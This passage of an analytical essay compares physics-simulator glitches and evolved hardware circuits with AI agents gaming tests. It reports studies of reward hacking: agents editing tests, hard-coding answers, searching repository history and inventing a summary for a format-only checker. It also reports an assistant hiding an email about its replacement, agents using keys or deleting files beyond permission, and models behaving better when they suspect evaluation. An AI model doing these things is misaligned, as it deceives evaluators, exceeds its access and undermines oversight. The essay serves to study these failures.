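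That condition fails for glitches. Every version of the simulator has the same collision code, whatever its friction setting. If Code Bullet's walker had trained under a thousand combinations of mass and friction, its overlapping legs might have pushed it along in all of them. The simulation optimisation bias wouldn't detect this, because its formula compares a sample of simulators with the whole family of simulators, not with the real world. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the real machine lies within the range, which nobody can guarantee. Every policy had a larger reality gap on their cart, which they attribute to effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear.

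Randomising can still remove some glitches by accident. Sims's jumping creatures had to bring two corners together in a certain way, which small changes in mass or timing might have prevented. Randomising would not remove an exploit that works under a wide range of conditions.

A third remedy is to fit the simulator to the machine. Engineers run the robot, record what happens, and adjust the simulator until it predicts the recordings. Muratore and colleagues describe two refinements. A 2019 method uses real data to adjust the whole range of random parameters. A 2017 method keeps the simulator's physics unchanged and learns to alter the actions, so that an altered action in the simulator has the same effect as the original action on the robot. But recordings cover only movements the robot has already made, so a simulator can match all of them and still be badly wrong about an odd movement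 that an optimiser will try later.

Trials on the hardware itself can catch faults in the simulator's code as well as wrong numbers. Jakobi and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which simulated controllers transferred badly to a Khepera, but worked well after a few more generations of evolution on the real robot. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot, built by Antoine Cully and colleagues, that used simulation only to prepare a large repertoire of gaits, including one in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. When the real robot was damaged, it tried gaits from the repertoire until it found one that still worked, which took less than two minutes. A gait that depended on a glitch would waste a trial or two, as long as it didn't break anything.

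Policies trained in simulators still transfer unevenly to physical robots. In the 2026 experiment by Sharma and colleagues, the policy trained in a conventional simulator usually closed a real drawer but usually failed to put an eggplant in a basket. A robot that fails more than half its attempts has either lost some ability or never learned it, but its builders can't tell from the success rate alone whether to look for an exploit, a wrong friction value or a task that is hard.

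### Circuits that evolved on real hardware

All of these cases start with an inaccurate simulator. In two experiments on electronic circuits, researchers instead tested every candidate on physical components, without a simulator.

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a chip whose small logic cells a computer can rewire by loading new settings. An evolutionary algorithm chose the 1,800 bits of settings for a ten-by-ten corner of the chip. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, at about 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. Engineers would normally give such a circuit a clock or external timing components. Thompson provided neither, although each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds and the slower tone takes a millisecond per cycle.

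A circuit that copied its input to its output could get a small positive score, and evolution got stuck on such circuits. Thompson adjusted two constants in the scoring formula so that copying scored zero. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held them at constant values, one after another, and kept each one fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of these had no connected path by which they could influence the output. The story about a disconnected logic gate is a slightly simplified account of this result. Fixing most of the unconnected cells had only a small effect, such as an occasional stray pulse. Fixing one of them ruined the circuit, but two working connections passed through that cell, even though its own output went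 nowhere. Thompson suggested that the cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Designers of digital circuits treat each cell as a switch that is either on or off, and they follow rules that keep this true. Evolution was not constrained by these rules, so it worked with the transistors' actual physical behavior, including voltages between on and off and influences between parts that the diagram shows as separate.

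The circuit was sensitive to temperature and to its position on the chip. During evolution the chip's casing had stayed within five degrees of 31.2 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated it to 43.0 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones began to flicker briefly to the wrong value. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature, but it still worked imperfectly at these other temperatures. When Thompson moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

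*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the second experiment, in which Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator with a frequency within 1 percent of the target. Some of the other circuits did not oscillate steadily but scored well because they acted as radios, amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory. The printed tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

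Layzell rewarded a strong output, even if it was noise, because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate. When he rewarded only the frequency and strength of real oscillation, evolution had no early successes to improve on. The reward for strong output was an intermediate reward, much like the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners, and it had a similar side effect.

Another circuit needed the oscilloscope that Layzell was using to measure it, because current flowed to earth through the instrument. Some genuine oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading the design restarted them, whether or not the iron was plugged in, but only if the switches were set in the original order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change an oscillator's frequency by up to 30 percent.

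Dharna and colleagues observe that the radio exploit needed a physical medium. Bird and Layzell explain that a programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences can reach a simulated circuit, and wouldn't think to include a nearby computer. When Bird and Layzell simulated their oscillators, with all the stray capacitance they expected the real circuits to have, the simulated versions didn't oscillate. The reality gap therefore includes the many real effects that a simulator leaves out, as well as any effects that exist only in the simulator.

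### Whether reality has bugs

Thompson's circuit and the radio both obeyed the laws of physics, so in a literal sense reality still has no bugs. People had wrongly assumed that unconnected cells don't affect each other, in the first case, and that an oscillator's signal comes from the oscillator, in the second. Krakovna and colleagues called the sliding walker a failure of abstraction, and that description fits these cases at least as well.

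They also weaken the claim that a hardware test will expose an exploit. That claim holds for a policy from a simulator, because the real machine is a new environment. Thompson's and Layzell's circuits had already passed thousands of rounds of selection on real hardware, so another test on the same bench would have found nothing wrong. The problems appeared when something changed that nobody had considered part of the test, such as the temperature or a soldering iron.

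But the circuits are weak evidence that physical machines have many harmful exploits. Thompson's circuit did what he wanted, and Lehman and colleagues list it under unexpected but valid solutions, separately from the bugs. Layzell's successful oscillators also worked under the right conditions. The radio was a failure, but a better objective would have excluded it.

Being able to run many trials quickly also made these results possible. Thompson ran about 250,000 five-second trials in two to three weeks. A robot that needed a minute per trial would take almost six months to do as many, and its parts would wear out. A search on a physical robot therefore usually has far fewer chances to find an obscure effect.

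Thompson proposed domain randomisation with real chips as a remedy. He planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to reward designs that worked on all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so this wouldn't slow evolution down. He warned that the approach might not work, because no set of tests could cover every combination of conditions.

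## Exploitable bugs where AI agents work in software

A robot that exploits a simulator bug to gain free energy can't do the same in the real world, because the bug exists only in the simulator. But an AI agent that works in software may still find exploitable bugs once it is deployed. Krakovna and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a traffic management system. Its designers might assume, perhaps without ever thinking about it, that the traffic-routing software has no bugs or security holes. If they were wrong, a sufficiently clever optimiser could find a bug and exploit it on real roads.

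The bug isn't specified, but an invented example shows what it might be. Suppose the software leaves journeys of more than an hour out of its average travel time, and 1,000 cars currently take 20 minutes each. The optimiser delays 200 cars so that their journeys take 90 minutes, which lets the other 800 get through in 15. The true average rises to 30 minutes, but the recorded average falls to 15. Feldt's overflow similarly made a dangerous landing look gentle.

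Suppose that traffic lights turn green for any vehicle that reports being an ambulance, without checking. An optimiser that labels ordinary cars as ambulances would get them through faster, and a trial on real roads would confirm it. Unlike a simulator's free energy, this benefit is real, but the false labels delay other drivers, as well as patients in real ambulances.

### Which exploits survive deployment

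The traffic system is hypothetical, but language models already work as agents in software. Such an agent gets a task in ordinary language, reads files, runs commands or searches the web, and uses the results to choose its next step. Developers train and test it on dedicated computers, and customers later run it on their own machines. A physics engine only simulates physical objects, but a test computer may run the same programs that the agent will use at work, so a bug in one of those programs would be present in both places.

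Not every exploit carries over, though. In November 2025 the AI centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published an account of agents cheating in evaluations, including several cases found by other groups. One comes from SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which agents fix bugs in real programs. Each task is supposed to start from the program as it was before its programmers fixed the bug. Users discovered that agents were searching the program's recorded history and finding information about its later state.

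This was a fault in the environment, closely parallel to a physics glitch. The task of repairing a bug was sound, and searching the history would not have helped the agents if it had ended where the designers assumed it did. Like free energy in a simulator, the exploit also fails outside the test, because a programmer with a new bug has no future fix to find in the history.

Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models using search tools to look up the answers to benchmark questions. Blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15 percent. The environment was at fault here too, because the evaluators had left the answers accessible to the models. In ordinary work, however, users are usually glad when an agent finds a published answer.

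The cases from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, are more likely to recur at work. Its researchers saw models alter the tests or the scoring code, or obtain an existing answer that the evaluators used to check the models' work. Companies often keep a program's tests next to the program, and an agent may need permission to edit both. An agent that rewrites a failing test to make it pass can do the same on a customer's computer. The weakness in this case is that the agent can tamper with the test, even though the rest of the environment may be working perfectly.

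NIST calls all of this cheating, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule, because its purpose requires judging behavior against the evaluator's intent. That definition is sensible for checking whether a score measures what it appears to measure, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should have known better.

### Weak tests and impossible tasks

Two recent studies measured how often agents exploit loopholes, and both mostly concern bad tests. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them outside programming. They counted an action as gaming if it scored highly but the model's developers or users didn't intend it.

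| Setting | What counts as gaming | Why it scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Giving hostile customers the rating link less often than friendly ones | Only customers with the link can rate the agent |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant | The user doesn't hear of the rival |
| Sales | Logging an invalid sale to reach a quota | The tool counts the sale anyway |
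| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer that the grader is said to favour | The marking scheme is wrong |
| Multiple choice, reward revealed | Picking a misaligned action that is said to earn a high reward | The reward is bad |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing | The check looks only at format |
| Programming, easy problems | Passing every test, including a wrong one | One test expects a wrong answer |
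| Programming, hard problems | The same | The same |

The designers planted all of these loopholes, so none is an accidental bug. The sales setting comes closest to a glitch in the environment, because its tool counts sales that a sound system would reject. In the two settings with programming problems, the fault is in the scoring program, where the researchers had a language model rewrite one test to be subtly incorrect.

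Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on 154 hard programming problems and gave them plenty of opportunity to cheat. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, the test cases and a script that ran them, and it could edit all four files. It could therefore write the expected answers into its program or make the tests easier to pass. The researchers held back up to ten test cases per problem to catch programs that worked only on the visible ones.

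The tests were fair in 145 of the problems. In the other nine, they rejected some correct answers or included cases that broke the problem's rules. The figures below are for three commercial coding agents.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair tests: hard-coded answers or altered tests | 1 of 145 | 3 of 145 | 1 of 145 |
| Fair tests: partial solutions | 1 of 145 | 30 of 145 | 0 of 145 |
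| Faulty tests: hard-coded answers | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

A partial solution might calculate the answer for small inputs and return a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues treat this as misaligned but not as reward hacking, because it may be the agent's best effort.

Across the three agents combined, clear hacking occurred in about 1 percent of attempts with fair tests and 33 percent of attempts with faulty ones. The sample was only nine problems, but the gap is very wide. Agents could pass the fair tests without cheating, but some of the faulty tests expected an arbitrary output, so cheating was practically the only way to pass them. The agents were exploiting tests that were incomplete, wrong or open to editing, so neither figure measures how often they would exploit a bug in the surrounding software.

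NIST describes work at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that used deliberately impossible tasks. Some leading models cheated on a majority of them, and more capable models generally cheated more. Gabor and colleagues found the opposite among Anthropic's reasoning models, where the cheating rate fell as capability rose. Both results can be right, because a better programmer has less need to cheat on a solvable problem but still can't solve an impossible one. Gabor and colleagues warn, however, that cheating may only have moved to harder tasks than the ones they used.

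Claude Sonnet 3.7 was among the models least likely to game the eight settings, but it stood out for its high rate of hacking on the fair problems in *EvilGenie*. A model's score on one such test is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour on another, let alone in real work.

### How much artificial tests can show

One reason for scepticism about this whole line of evidence is that most of the cases in the published collections come from games, experiments and demonstrations, and the newer studies are artificial too. If a prompt states that a particular wrong answer will score highest, a model might reasonably take this as a hint about what the user wants. In the data-entry setting, the prompt even stated that the check would be loose.

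Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept part of this. They made some settings unrealistic to make them easy to run, and kept the exploits simple so weaker models could use them. They also admit some instructions may be ambiguous, but point out that most settings had at least one model with a low exploit rate. That is a fair reply, because it suggests the intended behaviour was clear enough for some models to follow.

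An artificial setting can also make a model look better than it is, because a model that suspects a test may behave more carefully than it would at work. The models in this study very rarely wrote that they might be under evaluation, but they could have suspected it without saying so, and most of the companies reveal little of their models' reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's remarks about being evaluated, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. So the artificial setting is a good reason to distrust the exact rates, but it doesn't show that the true rates are lower.

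*SpecBench* (2026) uses more realistic tasks, in which agents build whole systems of between 1,500 and 110,000 lines of code. The gaming it looks for comes from poor architecture, in which features exist in isolation, rather than from tampering with tests. This weakens the parallel with physics glitches, because a program whose parts pass their tests but don't work together exploits a gap in the tests, not a fault in the computer it runs on.

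### Finding a flaw without millions of games

A stronger objection is that agents at work should rarely find glitches if finding one takes a lot of trial and error. Box surfing, for example, appeared only after hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek, but a deployed agent usually gets one attempt at a task.

The Q\*bert agent could not read the game's code, so it could learn what scored well only by playing. A language model can sometimes find a flaw by reading code. In one attempt at the data-entry task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the file for an article it had to summarise was empty. It read the script that would check its work, saw that the script checked only the format, and made up a summary in that format.

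This example is weak evidence on its own, because the user's message had named the script and the flaw was in plain view. Finding an unknown bug in a large program is much harder. The agents that searched the history in SWE-bench Verified are better evidence, because nobody had planted that fault for them to find. There is also evidence from computer security, where Google has built language models into its fuzzing tools. These tools feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails, and with language models they find potential security problems more effectively than traditional methods do.

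Fuzzing also weakens the assumption that an agent gets few trials in deployment. An agent that can run code may be able to test a small program on thousands of inputs within a single task, without the delay and wear of trials on a physical robot.

If models find exploits by reasoning, more reasoning should lead to more exploits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this with six models, and all six gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low. However, the error bars overlapped for three models, and every model had at least one setting in which extra reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it. Some exploits therefore seem not to depend on reasoning, which weakens the idea that models find them that way but doesn't make the behavior much less worrying.

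Many customers also use the same model. Codex hard-coded answers in one of 145 problems with fair tests. If that rate held for other work, the chance of at least one case in 1,000 independent tasks would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{144}{145}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.999.$$

A rate based on a single case is very uncertain, but even a much lower rate would produce some incidents across millions of tasks. Deployment normally lacks the selection that made older agents exploit bugs so persistently. An agent that finds an exploit in one customer's project is no more likely to use it in the next, unless something stores the success and reuses it.

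Some software does store successes. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a research system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The aim was to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. In one experiment that began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding comments that listed skills its simple code didn't involve, and the second model labelled the puzzles according to those comments. Mislabelled puzzles filled most of the archive. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labelling model. This was a weak test because the fault lay in the labelling model, but the system did allow repeated attempts and keep a record of what had worked.

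### Habits carried over from training

Developers run millions of trials during training, and their training environments contain faults. A model may learn to exploit those faults and continue looking for similar ones after release. A model that has learned to look for the easiest way to satisfy a checking program could use that approach on almost any task, whereas a twitch that works in Sims's simulated water is useless anywhere else.

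According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a released model, tends to write code for particular test cases, and attributes this partly to training that rewarded the behavior. This fits the model's high hacking rate in *EvilGenie*.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for a more general effect by comparing four pairs of models with public weights. The second model in each pair was the first after further reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. In one pair, this training also included another method. The second model gamed more in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 percent. A model that had gamed 10 percent of the time would therefore rise to between 13 and 27 percent.

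The rate rose by an average of 301 percent in the programming settings, to about four times its earlier level, and by 43 percent in the others. One would expect a larger rise in programming if the models had picked up habits from programming exercises. But the further training also made the models more capable, and some of the earlier ones couldn't get far enough in data entry to cheat, so part of the increase must be new ability rather than a new inclination. The researchers also couldn't inspect the training of the leading commercial models, so they couldn't tell whether those models had learned to exploit faults or had just learned a style of reasoning that leads to exploits.

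*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), a more controlled study, found that cheating in just 1 percent of a model's fine-tuning examples was enough to cause severe hacking during later reinforcement learning, according to *SpecBench*'s summary. This is good evidence that a small habit can survive from one stage of training to the next and grow there. The study didn't test whether the habit would persist in a customer's environment, where no reward reinforces it.

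The falling rates among Anthropic's models in *EvilGenie* suggest that developers can train models not to game tasks, at least familiar ones, although Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all companies. Unlike Sims's swimmers, these models can also be given instructions, which reduce gaming. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't do, gaming in that setting fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7 percent. Telling models not to use the specific exploit brought the rate in the sales setting close to zero.

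Both instructions worked less well on the programming problems. The second also required the researchers to know the exploit in advance, but in the traffic example the designers don't know the bug exists.

### Whether testing would stop such agents first

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real situations. They acknowledge that such training is notorious for producing specification gaming, and discuss the boat race as an example.

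Their main reason is that organisations extend trust gradually. Before a system gets to make important decisions, it has to perform reliably in less important ones, and a system that takes commands too literally would fail there. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down at once and redesign it. They call *catastrophic* misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question.

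This argument works well against conspicuous failures but less well against exploits that pass the test, because gaming consists of passing tests. In three cases in *EvilGenie*, Claude Code wrote a partial solution that passed both the visible and the hidden test cases. NIST is likewise concerned that a good score may not measure what the evaluator thinks it does. The ambulance bug would be especially hard to catch, because journey times would improve in small trials as well as large ones.

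Besides running tests, Gabor and colleagues asked language models to judge whether each program was a genuine attempt. On the fair problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and, as far as the researchers know, missed nothing. They had only 12 confirmed cases of hacking or partial solutions to check the judges against, and they didn't review every program that the judges passed, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

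AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes a different part of the argument. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious organisations, such as hospitals choosing a tool to predict sepsis, while the most aggressive adopters will set the pace of adoption. It cites a survey in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their institutions. It also cites the social network X, whose chatbot Grok produced hours of extreme and abusive posts after an update. The company took Grok down only briefly, and millions of people kept using it.

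The Grok case is a counterexample to the idea that bad behaviour leads to a thorough redesign before people rely on a system again. Together with the doctors' questions, it shows that people adopt AI with less testing than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But neither Grok's posts nor the doctors' questions involved an agent exploiting a bug, and asking a chatbot for advice is different from giving it control of a city's traffic lights, so these examples don't show what an untested agent would do.

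Narayanan and Kapoor's second defence suits the traffic example better. They want most protection to come from outside the AI system, for instance by hardening critical infrastructure and finding security holes before attackers do. If engineers make the traffic lights check for a real ambulance, the exploit stops working for any optimiser or human cheat. However, as with any patch, somebody has to find the hole first.

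### Cases from real machines and ordinary use

Few of the cases in the studies above come from deployed products. Dharna and colleagues describe one that involved a real machine, though not a product. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to hold hot plasma in place with a fusion reactor's magnetic coils. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible, but it did so partly by using coils meant for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists asked the team never to do it again. The team removed the network's control of those coils and retrained it successfully.

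The coils worked normally, so no bug was involved. The controller had exploited a limit that engineers knew about but had not written down. Experts noticed the problem in an early experiment and corrected it, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes how language models in ordinary use sometimes use access keys they shouldn't, change settings they weren't supposed to touch, delete files or cross security boundaries to succeed at difficult tasks. Anthropic calls this "overeagerness" and has reported it in the documents it publishes about its models. The essay's author has seen some of it personally, but not much, and considers other problems more common.

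These incidents resemble the ambulance bug more than a twitching swimmer. A key that the agent can reach but shouldn't use still works as designed. Often no program has malfunctioned, and the owner has assumed that the agent wouldn't use the access it had. It is unclear how often this happens, because one person's impression doesn't establish a rate, and both *EvilGenie* and the study of eight settings counted behaviour in tests, not among customers.
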